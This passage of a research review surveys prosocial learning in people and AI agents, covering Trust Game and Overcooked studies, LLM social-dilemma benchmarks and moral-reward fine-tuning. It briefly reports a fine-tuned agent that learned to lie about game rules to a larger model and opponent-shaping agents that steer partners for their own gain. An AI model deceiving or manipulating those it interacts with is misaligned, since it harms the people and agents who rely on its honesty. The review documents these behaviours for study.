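Alternatively, people may learn in the same way for everyone but care less about a stranger's points. If values start at zero, halving the reward has exactly the same effect on choices as doubling the temperature. None of the four models varied the temperature alone, so the researchers did not test this explanation separately. However, a model that varied both the temperature and the learning rate did worse than one that varied only the learning rate, which is some evidence against it. Anyone building an artificial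 agent from these results needs to know which explanation is right, because the learning-rate explanation requires a different learning rule, while this one requires only a different reward.

### How people combine outcomes for themselves and others

*Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* separates habit from planning, a distinction that a single learning rate leaves out. When choosing for someone else, participants relied on habitual values as much as when choosing for themselves, but they updated those values more slowly and made less use of a mental model of the task. The size of these differences depended on participants' social value orientation.

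When an action's outcomes for oneself and for another person conflict, people seem to learn about them separately. In *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023) had participants learn to make choices that traded money for themselves against electric shocks to another person. A model that learned to expect each outcome separately described their choices better than one that learned a single combined value.

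The two models differ most when circumstances change. Suppose a symbol earns a player money that she values at 1 and causes a shock that she values at −0.8. A combined learner stores only the sum, 0.2. If the experimenter announces that the money has stopped, this learner keeps choosing the symbol until it corrects the value through experience. A learner with separate expectations can leave out the money and immediately value the symbol at −0.8.

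Reward exchange, SVO and inequity aversion all combine the rewards into one number before the agent learns from it. If Fornari and colleagues' result holds more widely, these algorithms may represent people's motives roughly correctly but still learn differently from people.

Learning for others also seems to depend partly on particular areas of the brain. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) found that damage to two parts of the anterior cingulate cortex specifically disrupted prosocial learning. This makes Berg's proposal to copy the brain's prosocial algorithms a little more plausible, but writing code for them would require knowing much more than where the process happens.

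### Agents that play the Trust Game

Researchers can also let a model play a whole game and compare its behaviour with that of people. *Reinforcement Learning, Social Value Orientation, and Decision Making* (Duggins, Stewart and Eliasmith, 2022) does this with the Trust Game. On each of five turns, an investor receives ten coins and sends some of them to a trustee, who gets three times as many and decides how many to return. If the investor sends all ten, the trustee gets 30 and can return 15, more than the investor's original ten, or keep everything.

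In the study, 198 people each played 30 games against programs that became more generous when the player was generous and greedier when the player was greedy. Afterwards, 83 said they had tried to earn points only for themselves, and 115 said they had wanted a high score for both players.

The artificial agents learned from the reward

r = own coins + wₒ × partner's coins − wᵢ × |difference between them|

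which uses fixed weights instead of a target angle. Selfish agents had both weights at zero, and prosocial agents had random weights between 0 and 0.5. With low weights, even a "prosocial" agent has reason to be greedy when there are no more turns to come. If a trustee has 30 coins and both weights are 0.25, keeping everything is worth 30 − 7.5 = 22.5 and splitting equally is worth 15 + 3.75 = 18.75. With both weights at 0.5, keeping everything is worth only 15 and splitting is worth 22.5.

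Duggins and colleagues built two kinds of agent, a neural network trained by Q-learning and a learner that recalls similar situations from memory. They compared how much prosocial and selfish players differed:

| | People | Neural network | Memory-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra share of available coins that prosocial players gave | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Reduction in last-turn defection by prosocial trustees (percentage points) | 16 | 34 | 22 |

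The differences are in the same direction for people and agents, but their sizes don't match well. Many agents returned more than half of their coins as trustees, which people rarely did. The extra terms in the reward made agents more generous, but the prosocial agents did not match the prosocial people significantly better than the selfish agents did.

The agents also took 200 to 400 games to develop coherent strategies, compared with about 15 for people, who presumably already knew a lot about trust and greed. The researchers gave the agents random weights, so they did not test how well the formula describes a particular person. They could test this by fitting the two weights to someone's early games and predicting that person's later ones.

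### Inferring altruism from play

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward and learns how to earn it. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li et al., 2025) used the inverse method to estimate how much people valued helping another player.

The game is a version of Overcooked, a video game in which cooks make and deliver soup. Two cooks work in separate halves of a kitchen and have separate scores. The left cook is close to the onions, while the right cook has to walk much further to get them. The left cook can help by putting an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this lowers the left cook's own score because it takes time away from making soup.

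The researchers recruited 300 US adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played three 60-second rounds with a computer-controlled partner they believed was another player. In the first round, as the left cook, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants 0.14. Sharing varied widely within both groups, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21 respectively.

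From the first round, Oliveira and colleagues extracted 2,958 short sequences that began when a player picked up an onion and ended when the player put it in a pot or on the bridge. Only 476 of these, about 16%, ended on the bridge. The researchers then estimated a reward function for each group:

1. They started with a neural network that assigned a reward to each situation from 18 numbers, such as the cook's position and whether the other cook had an onion.
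2. They trained an agent with PPO to maximise this reward.
3. They compared how often the agent and the people ended up in each situation.
4. They adjusted the network to give more reward to situations that people reached more often than the agent, and less to those they reached less often. Then they repeated the process from step 2.

The estimated value of the other cook having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group, on a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1. The researchers manually transferred both pairs of values to a game in which an agent with a regular income can give money to a poorer one. The agent with the Latino group's values donated more often.

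This shows that an inferred reward can guide an agent in a new game. As Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge, no people played the donation game, so the result does not show that people's behaviour carries over in the same way. An agent that places more value on the other player having money would be expected to give more away.

The difference between the groups may not be entirely cultural. Women made up 78% of the White participants but 52% of the Latino ones, and the researchers mention that gender also influenced behaviour in their data. Participants received a fixed payment, so helping lowered their score but not their pay. They might have been less generous if they had been paid for each soup.

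The motive for helping is also uncertain. A player may pass an onion because she wants the other cook to do well, because the other cook has called for help, or because she hopes for help later. The later rounds provide some evidence of reciprocity. In the second round, players moved to the harder side, and half of them had a partner who gave them onions. When players returned to the easier side in the third round, those who had been given onions shared much more than they had in the first round, while the others shared about as much as before. The estimated reward functions cannot reproduce this change, because they come from the first round and none of their 18 inputs records the partner's past behaviour.

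### Stand-in human partners in Overcooked

In the more common version of Overcooked, both cooks receive the same reward for every soup, so selfish and prosocial agents have the same goal. The game therefore tests whether an agent can coordinate with a person but doesn't distinguish prosocial agents from selfish ones.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded pairs of people playing a cooking game in five kitchens. After discarding unfinished and very poor games, they had 76 left. They then used behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict what a person would do next in a given situation. They made one clone from half the games to train agents with, and a second from the other half to test them with, so an agent could not score well simply by learning the quirks of its test partner.

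When paired with the second clone, agents trained with the first did much better than agents trained only with other agents. The researchers then had 60 people each play with one type of agent. The agents trained with a clone again scored significantly higher overall. They had a clear lead in three kitchens and scored about the same as the best alternative in the other two. But their advantage was smaller than it had been with the second clone.

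Agents trained with copies of themselves did better with real people than with the clone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this was because people adapt. In one small kitchen, these agents always carried soup out by the same route, even when someone was standing in the way. People learned to move aside, but the clone could not.

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, reached the opposite conclusion about the value of human data. They trained 32 agents separately and saved each at three stages: untrained, half-skilled and expert. They then trained a new agent to play well with all 96 partners. In a test with 114 people, this agent scored higher than one trained with a model that imitated human play, and people preferred it as a partner.

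However, the two agents differed in more than whether their training used human data. The new agent trained with 96 partners of varied skill, while the other trained with a single clone based on half of a set of only 25 games. When Strouse and colleagues left out the less skilled versions of the partners, the new agent's deliveries with a stand-in human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 soups per game, so variety was clearly important. The comparison between the two agents is therefore good evidence for training with varied partners but weak evidence that human data is unnecessary.

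In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a way to get variety from human data too. They trained a model to summarise each recorded player's style as a short list of numbers and to predict the player's actions from it. They could then draw new lists to generate as many different partners as they wanted. Agents trained with these partners did better with real people, whether the model had learned from human or simulated play. Contrary to earlier results, they found that human data gave better performance, especially in more complex kitchens.

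Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent without human data by varying both its partners and the kitchens. In a test with 73 people in two kitchens not used in training, the agent scored higher than five alternatives. But they did not compare it with Liang and colleagues' agents trained on human play, so we don't know whether human data would have helped.

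### What recorded behaviour can test

Three of these datasets are public:

| Dataset | What people did | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial learning task with young and older adults | chose symbols for themselves, a stranger or no one | 152 people, 144 choices each |
| Oliveira and colleagues | played Overcooked with separate scores | 300 people, three rounds each |
| Carroll and colleagues | played Overcooked with a shared reward | 76 two-player games of about 1,200 steps |

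These datasets are small by the standards of reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues' games contain about 90,000 steps, whereas each of Zhang and colleagues' agents trained for 3 billion. This much human data is enough to fit a simple model or test an algorithm, but not to teach an agent everything it needs.

The most direct use of a dataset is to test how well an algorithm predicts human choices. At each step, the algorithm is given what the person saw and assigns a probability to every possible action. It scores well if it gave a high probability to the action the person took. To compare a prosocial rule fairly with an ordinary one, researchers should fit both to the same people and test them on others. They should also include a simple model based only on how often people choose each action. In Oliveira and colleagues' sequences, for example, a model that always predicts "keep the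 onion" is right 84% of the time, even though it does not represent altruism at all.

A clone that predicts people's actions well can still play badly. Carroll and colleagues' clones predicted actions fairly well, but in full games they sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other. A small mistake can put a clone in a situation that no person in the data faced, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. The researchers had to add a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place.

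People in a recording also cannot respond to a new partner. Suppose researchers record a fishing game in which everyone takes three fish a day, and then want to test a prosocial agent that takes only one. The other players might follow its example, or they might take the fish it leaves. Both are consistent with the recording, because nobody in it took just one.

A stand-in partner's answer to this question is a guess based on other situations. The guess is likely to be especially poor for agents that work by changing how others behave, such as those that use reciprocity or opponent shaping. If the stand-in never adapts, these agents will seem to have no effect, and if it always forgives, an exploitative agent will seem better than it is.

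Testing agents with people is slow and expensive, so stand-ins for human partners are still useful for deciding which agents are worth testing that way. Strouse and colleagues used theirs for this before they recruited any people.

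## Tests with language-model agents

The agents in most grid worlds start with random policies, so their behavior comes from the training they receive in the experiment. A language model has already learned from human text, including textbooks on game theory, and its developer has trained it further to follow instructions. It may therefore tend to cooperate or defect before it receives any reward in the game. The baseline in a comparison is a model that already has such tendencies.

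Researchers test language-model agents in two ways. One is to prompt a finished model, describing the game in words and reading its moves from its replies. The model may see a record of earlier rounds, but its weights don't change. The other is reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains the model further on rewards from the game. Only fine-tuning lets researchers compare learning algorithms. If a prompted model leaves fish in the lake in a fishing game, the cause could be its training text, its developer's choices or the wording of the prompt. Prompting is still useful for finding out how a model behaves before fine-tuning and which games are too easy or too hard for it.

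### GovSim's shared resources

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called GovSim. In its fishing game, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what the others caught and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish die out. A run lasts at most 12 months.

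The agents can each take 10 tons a month from a full lake without reducing the stock. If each takes 12, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. A second month at that rate leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, too few for everyone to take 12 in the third month. Two other games, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three games, with instructions that avoided encouraging greed or cooperation. GPT-4o sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. Eight other models never did. Several of these had an efficiency of 16.7%, which is what a group gets if it takes all 100 tons in the first month instead of the 600 it could have taken over the year.

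These models are old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. They are also weak evidence about prosocial motives, since a selfish agent also has reason to leave fish for next month. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of overfishing. Groups lasted longer when the prompt made agents consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. This may have worked as a moral reminder or simply by getting the agents to calculate those effects.

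Another experiment tested whether cooperation would survive a selfish newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents played for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The number of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 8 (53%) to 5 (33%), which could be chance. But the average catch per agent fell by almost half, from 66 to 35. In one run, the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

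### The Concordia contest

Concordia applies Melting Pot's division between a game and its background players to games in which agents act and negotiate in words. A "game master" decides what happens as a result of each action. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes the 2024 contest, in which 25 teams submitted agents for five settings:

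- friends choosing a pub
- merchants haggling over fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike
- villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants playing small social dilemmas on a reality show.

All the agents used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by using a stronger one. The teams wrote only the code around the model, which could store memories, do calculations or prepare the prompt. The contest therefore compared this code rather than learning rules, but a comparison of learning rules would also need to keep the model the same.

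The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale where 0 is a scenario's lowest possible score and 1 is its highest. Only five did significantly better than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The gap between the best agents and the baseline was largest for persuasion.

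In the Melting Pot contest, agents could win by exploiting strangers. The Concordia organisers tried to prevent this by choosing mostly scenarios in which an agent can do well only by finding gains for both sides. But they held out only 14 scenarios, and several entrants reported much higher scores during development, so their agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. The average is therefore not a good estimate of how well even this one model could cooperate.

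### CoopEval and selfish instructions

A language model with selfish instructions can also cooperate because the rules reward it for doing so. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simultaneous version of the Trust Game, a three-player public goods game, and the Traveller's Dilemma, where two players each name a price and the one who names the lower price gains at the other's expense.

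The models played each game once without help, and also with one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, so they play five rounds on average.
- **Reputation:** Players change partners every round but can see a new partner's record.
- **Mediation:** Players may let a mediator choose their moves, knowing in advance what it will do. It might cooperate if everyone has delegated to it and defect otherwise.
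- **Contract:** Players agree on payments to each other that depend on their moves.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on them. For example, suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If they agree to a contract under which a lone defector must give the cooperator 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

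In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not applicable |
| Reputation, with the record of the partner's partners | 0.23 | not applicable |
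| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost always. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a stable cooperative outcome exists under all four mechanisms, given enough information and a high enough chance of further rounds. The large differences between the mechanisms therefore come from how the models played. Reputation worked especially badly. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet.

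In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified their choices by citing their own payoff, even when they cooperated. Cooperation in a single round with a stranger would be better evidence of a prosocial motive, as long as the model isn't instructed to maximise its own points.

Small additions to a game can matter as much as these mechanisms. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, found that letting agents send a single word raised cooperation in a four-player Stag Hunt from 0% to 48.3%. They also found that taking agents through a series of increasingly complex games lowered their payoffs by 27.4% in a public goods game with punishment.

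### Instructions to maximise total welfare

If selfish instructions lead models to defect, telling them to care about everyone might help. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, compared the two instructions in a game called Resource Commons. Four agents share 100 units of computing power. Each sees how much all four need and how valuable their tasks are, then makes one request. If the requests total more than 100 units, each agent gets a share in proportion to its request.

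GPT-4.1 Mini agents with no limit on requests had an efficiency of 0.997 when told to maximise their own payoff, but only 0.825 when told to maximise total welfare. Some of the welfare-maximising agents reasoned that they should request enough for the whole system. Suppose the agents need 10, 20, 30 and 40 units. If each asks for what it needs, all of them get enough. If the agent that needs 10 asks for 100 instead, it gets about 53 units, most of which it can't use, and the agent that needs 40 gets only 21.

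Abdullah X noticed this result in one of four models after the main analysis, and treats it as a hypothesis to test in a further study. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a prosocial objective makes a group do better. A hidden limit of 30 units per request raised the welfare agents' efficiency to 0.958.

The planned comparison concerned the limit, which worked the same way whether or not agents knew the number. However, revealing the number led some agents to request exactly 30 when they needed less. Such requests rose from 0 to 7 out of 256 under the selfish instruction and from 2 to 16 under the welfare instruction. Adding a sentence that told agents to request only what they needed reduced both counts to 0. The wording of the rules can change behaviour under either objective, so a comparison of objectives has to keep the wording the same.

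### Capability, reasoning and cooperation

In GovSim, the strongest models cooperated best. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports a contrasting result from a public goods game in which agents could choose to join a group that punishes free-riders. Traditional models mostly joined the group. Most reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, stayed out, contributed less and received lower payoffs.

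CoopEval's results suggest that reasoning does not fully explain defection. Two of its models that lacked special reasoning training or had reasoning switched off also defected in the one-round games. Gemini 3 Flash earned similar average payoffs with and without reasoning (0.63 and 0.65 with repetition, 0.87 and 0.85 with mediation). GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated about half the time in three of the four dilemmas without any mechanism. It also had the lowest average payoff under most of the mechanisms, so its generosity without them did not reflect skill at cooperating.

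*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that a model's provider explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, generation or reasoning ability. In competitive games, models from different providers played similarly, and close to what theory predicts. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, near the middle of the range for the models.

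These findings are consistent with each other if capability mainly makes a model better at whatever its instructions and the game favour. In GovSim, foresight keeps the fish stock from collapsing. In a one-round dilemma where the model is told to maximise its own points, defecting is the correct answer, so a model that defects may just be following instructions. A comparison of learning rules should therefore start both sides from the same model. Otherwise, a difference between developers could be mistaken for an effect of the prosocial rule.

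### Fine-tuning on individual or common reward

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of fine-tuning copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters: on each agent's own reward, on the sum of both agents' rewards, and with Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method that favours actions good for the partner when recent play has gone well.

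The ordinary learner used a multi-agent form of GRPO, a policy-gradient method that needs no critic. The algorithm runs several games from the same random starting conditions and calculates each game's advantage as its return minus the average return of the others. If four games return 40, 30, 30 and 20, the first has an advantage of 40 − 26.7 = 13.3.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy when they learned from their own reward, an outcome already familiar from small networks. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they were more cooperative before this training than after it.

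The most informative game is a new one, Trust-and-Split, in which two agents divide ten coins each round. Each agent gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Every coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents exchange messages about their hands, then claim coins at the same time. If they claim more than ten in total, they split the ten coins in proportion to their claims.

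The best joint plan is for the agent with the winning hand to take everything, which earns 100 and 0, or 50 each on average as the hands change. If both always claim all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 and 5, for an average of 27.5. These are the average rewards per round for the row agent when it plays with the column agent:

| Agent | With own-reward agent | With summed-reward agent | With Advantage Alignment |
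|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Summed reward | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Two summed-reward agents almost reach the maximum of 50, and two own-reward agents earn exactly the reward expected from pure greed. When one agent of each type is paired, the own-reward agent earns 50.6, only slightly more than the 49.9 a summed-reward agent would have earned in its place, but its partner's reward falls from 49.9 to 17.5.

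Advantage Alignment gives up some of the joint reward but loses little to greedy partners. It also exploits unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to their 37.1, as expected of a method that optimizes an agent's own reward. If each kind of agent met all three kinds equally often, agents trained on their own reward would average 36.0, those trained on summed reward 34.8, and those trained with Advantage Alignment 37.6. These averages are too close to rank the methods, since the result for pairs of Advantage Alignment agents alone had a standard deviation of 8.5 across training runs.

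Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to maximize their own reward against frozen partners. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to cheat. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, which would make the coins worth more to it, and the larger model accepted the claim. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the same kind of agent learned to cooperate.

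The method does not always work. Two of the eight training runs with Qwen produced greedy agents. With the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed text. The agents had trained partly against older versions of themselves, but when the researchers kept these varied partners and removed the opponent-shaping term, every run became greedy. Varied partners had been enough to produce cooperation in Weis and colleagues' experiment, but older copies of one model may be too alike to have the same effect.

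Agents can also use opponent shaping to exploit their opponents. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* describes ShapeLLM, a method for training a language model to influence how its opponent learns. The shaping agents steered their opponents towards outcomes that mainly benefited the shaper in games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and towards cooperation in a Stag Hunt and a modified Prisoner's Dilemma.

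### Moral rewards and transfer to other games

A model fine-tuned on one game is useful as a prosocial agent only if its behaviour carries over to other games. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The ordinary version learned from its own payoff. A "utilitarian" version learned from the total of both payoffs, and a "deontological" version lost reward for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. They also showed that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish policy.

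The models were then tested on four other matrix games, and some of the moral policies carried over. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that these games are too similar to the training game to prove generalisation. The objection seems fair, because a rule such as "cooperate if the partner just did" can work in several two-by-two games even if the model has learned nothing that applies to situations such as fishing quotas or office politics.

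*Pedagogical Games* reports transfer to less similar situations. Training on purely numerical games with moral rewards reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive environments with unrelated content. This happened only when the training games were repeated public goods games rather than two-player games of reciprocity, and only when their complexity suited the model's ability. If this result holds up, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the usual training game, may be a poor choice. But 35% is the largest reduction, so the typical effect may be much smaller.

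Supervised fine-tuning can also give a model moral preferences. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples of the best choices for a player with a given utility function. The moral function gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The designer works out the best choices beforehand and the model learns to imitate them, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning has to discover them through play. A difference between a supervised moral model and a selfish model trained by reinforcement could therefore come from the training method, so the fair control is a selfish model trained on examples in the same way.

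How closely the reward matches the desired social effect also affects what a model learns. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) covers games such as Avalon, in which players have hidden roles. Fine-tuned agents became particularly good at inferring roles and predicting decisions. They learned to sway other players' votes when the reward explicitly captured this influence.

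Transfer can be harmful as well as helpful. Fine-tuning changes the network the model uses for every task, so a model that has learned to share coins may become worse at arithmetic or give way in negotiations where its user wanted it to bargain. The malformed output from Olmo 3 is an extreme case of lost ability. To find milder losses, researchers can test the original model, the selfish version and the prosocial version on the same unrelated tasks. If both fine-tuned versions lose ability, the cause is probably fine-tuning in general, but if only the prosocial version does, the cause is more likely its reward.

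### Familiar games in disguise

A language model has probably read many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it may just be repeating what textbooks recommend. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in this game, and suspect this is because the game is simple or appears often in training text.

Renaming the game is the easiest precaution. Piche and colleagues removed every mention of the Prisoner's Dilemma and called the moves A and B. Tennant and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with a disguised description and with the move names swapped. Swapping names matters especially for fine-tuned models, because a model may have learned to answer "A" without learning what A does.

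A model may still recognise a renamed game from its payoffs. A new game such as Trust-and-Split avoids this for models trained before its publication, though later models' training data may include descriptions of it. Researchers can also tell a different story around the same payoffs. GovSim's three stories are mathematically equivalent, yet models did better with fish than with sheep or pollution. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishing game is easier because it has only one quantity to follow. The models' training data may also have included more about overfishing, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

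Framing a game as a story can hide the game, but it can also add moral cues. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) adds these cues deliberately, placing the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game in situations where the most profitable action is also unethical. If a model cooperates more in these situations than in the plain game, it may be responding to the ethical language rather than recognizing the underlying game.

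A stricter test would keep the story and change the payoffs. In the fishing game, researchers could let the lake refill completely every month no matter how few fish remain, and state this clearly in the rules. Leaving half the fish would then benefit nobody. A model that caught more would be responding to how its actions affect the group, rather than repeating a familiar lesson about overfishing by still urging restraint.

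## Scaling to more agents and longer training

Most of the comparisons so far used between two and seven agents and a fixed amount of training. Whether a prosocial rule would keep its advantage in a larger group or a longer run is a question of scalability, a word that researchers use for at least four quantities. Each needs its own graph:

| Quantity | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis |
|---|---|---|
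| Simulation speed | copies of the game running in parallel | steps per second |
| Training needed | training steps | return, with a line at the target score |
| Cost of a larger group | number of agents | computing time and memory per million steps |
| Lasting advantage | number of agents, then training steps | prosocial return minus ordinary return |

In the last graph, return per agent is more informative than the group's total, which can rise simply because more agents are picking apples.

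### Simulation speed

Guo and colleagues wrote SocialJax with JAX, a Python library that can run thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. They measured its speed with agents that acted at random, using one Nvidia A100 processor and 14 ordinary processor cores. These are the steps per second:

| Game | Melting Pot, 1 copy | SocialJax, 1 copy | 128 copies | 1,024 copies | 4,096 copies |
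|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12,000 | 2,000 | 260,000 | 1.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Harvest: Open | 3,700 | 1,200 | 110,000 | 500,000 | 790,000 |
| Clean Up | 2,700 | 1,100 | 100,000 | 430,000 | 610,000 |

A single copy of Coins runs six times slower in SocialJax than in Melting Pot, so SocialJax's speed advantage comes entirely from running many copies in parallel. The advantage levels off as copies are added. Quadrupling the number of copies of Clean Up from 1,024 to 4,096 raises the speed by only about 40%.

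Training for a billion steps of Coins takes under 3 hours in SocialJax. Guo and colleagues estimate that a billion steps in Melting Pot would take about 150 hours with RLlib and 1,300 hours with Stable-Baselines3, two general-purpose reinforcement learning libraries. They extrapolated both estimates from measured speeds.

These times compare whole training set-ups, including the games. A billion steps in 150 hours is about 1,900 steps per second, but one copy of the original Coins can run at 12,000 steps per second with random agents. Most of the 150 hours is presumably spent choosing actions, updating networks and moving data. A better training library might close much of the gap without changing the game.

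Melting Pot and SocialJax also differ in their maps and in what agents observe. Melting Pot gives each agent an 88 × 88 pixel image covering 11 × 11 squares of the map. SocialJax gives it a symbol for each square, so the agent doesn't have to learn to recognize objects such as apples. The difference in observations is smaller in practice, since the academic entrants in the Melting Pot Contest had already shrunk each square to one pixel. Given these differences, a result in one suite doesn't replicate a result in the other, even when the game has the same name.

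Guo and colleagues also timed seven of their games with 20 agents. With 4,096 copies, Harvest: Open hardly slowed down, running at 780,000 steps per second. Clean Up unexpectedly sped up, from 610,000 steps per second with 7 agents to 1.3 million with 20, and they don't explain why. Since the agents acted at random, the test leaves out the computation needed for learning, which is where prosocial and ordinary rules differ.

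### Training needed to reach a score

Researchers can compare how fast two rules learn by setting a target return and counting the steps until each rule reaches it and stays there. Staying there matters in Harvest, where the baselines in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* peaked early and then declined. By the end of training, the baseline agents earned less as each episode went on because they had eaten nearly all the apples. The agents with the combined preference for altruism and fairness kept earning at an almost constant rate.

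Algorithms trained for the same number of steps can also differ in how often they update their networks. Guo and colleagues list 300 million steps for both IPPO and MAPPO in Clean Up. In their settings, IPPO collects 256,000 steps of play before each round of learning and MAPPO collects only 400, so IPPO goes through about 1,200 rounds and MAPPO through 750,000. IPPO updates its network many more times in each round, but still makes only about 1.2 million updates in total, compared with 6 million for MAPPO. Which method looks faster could therefore depend on whether return is plotted against steps, updates or hours.

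*marl-jax* (Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar, 2023) describes a fast training set-up in which many copies of the game run without waiting for the learner and fetch its latest policy only from time to time. The learner therefore trains on games played by slightly outdated policies. With several agents, its partners' policies in those games are also slightly outdated, which could matter for an algorithm that tries to influence how its partners learn. The prosocial and ordinary algorithms should therefore be trained with the same set-up.

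### How cost grows with the number of agents

Sharing an average reward takes little computation. With 100 agents, the algorithm adds up the 100 rewards once, and each agent subtracts its own to find what the others received. Inequity aversion compares every agent with every other, which takes 9,900 subtractions, but these are trivial compared with running a neural network. The growing number of pairs becomes a problem only when each pair needs a lot of computation.

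Setting separate incentives for each partner can take a lot of computation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes "top-down" schemes, in which a designer sets incentives for a whole population, from "bottom-up" ones, in which agents reward each other directly. A designer who rewards each of 100 agents has to set 100 incentives at every step. If each agent instead sets a separate incentive for every other agent, the total is 9,900.

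Willis and colleagues point out that payments for particular actions also require a strategy that covers every combination of actions in every state. Seven agents with eight possible actions each produce about 2.1 million combinations per state. A neural network can generalise across them, but it still has to learn far more than it would for reward exchange, which needs only one share, agreed in advance.

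The number of reputation scores that agents exchange can grow even faster. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces COOPER, in which every agent keeps a score for each member of the population and sends the full list to its neighbours. If all n agents are neighbours, they receive n²(n−1) scores in total at each exchange, which is 900 for 10 agents and 990,000 for 100. If each agent has a fixed number of neighbours, the total grows only in proportion to n².

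Song and colleagues pair agents at random from populations of 10. In a larger population, an agent would meet each partner less often and so have less evidence about it.

Modelling how others learn usually takes the most computation. A LOLA agent must calculate how a change in its own policy would alter the direction of each partner's next update. This calculation is harder than an ordinary policy update, and a group of n agents needs n(n−1) of them. Methods that treat a partner's whole course of learning as one long game avoid this calculation but need more experience. In the tournament of shaping methods, one course of learning in a matrix game lasted 1,000 rounds, so such a method had to play all 1,000 to see one complete example of the learning it was trying to influence.

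Some newer methods avoid much of this cost. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) replaces the look-ahead with an extra reward for reciprocating within the episode, which an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise. Advantage Alignment is cheap for a different reason. The formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* contains a sum over all the other agents, but agent i's past advantages are the same in every term, so one can take them outside the sum:

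new Aᵢ = Aᵢ + βγ · Pᵢ · (S − Aᵢ)

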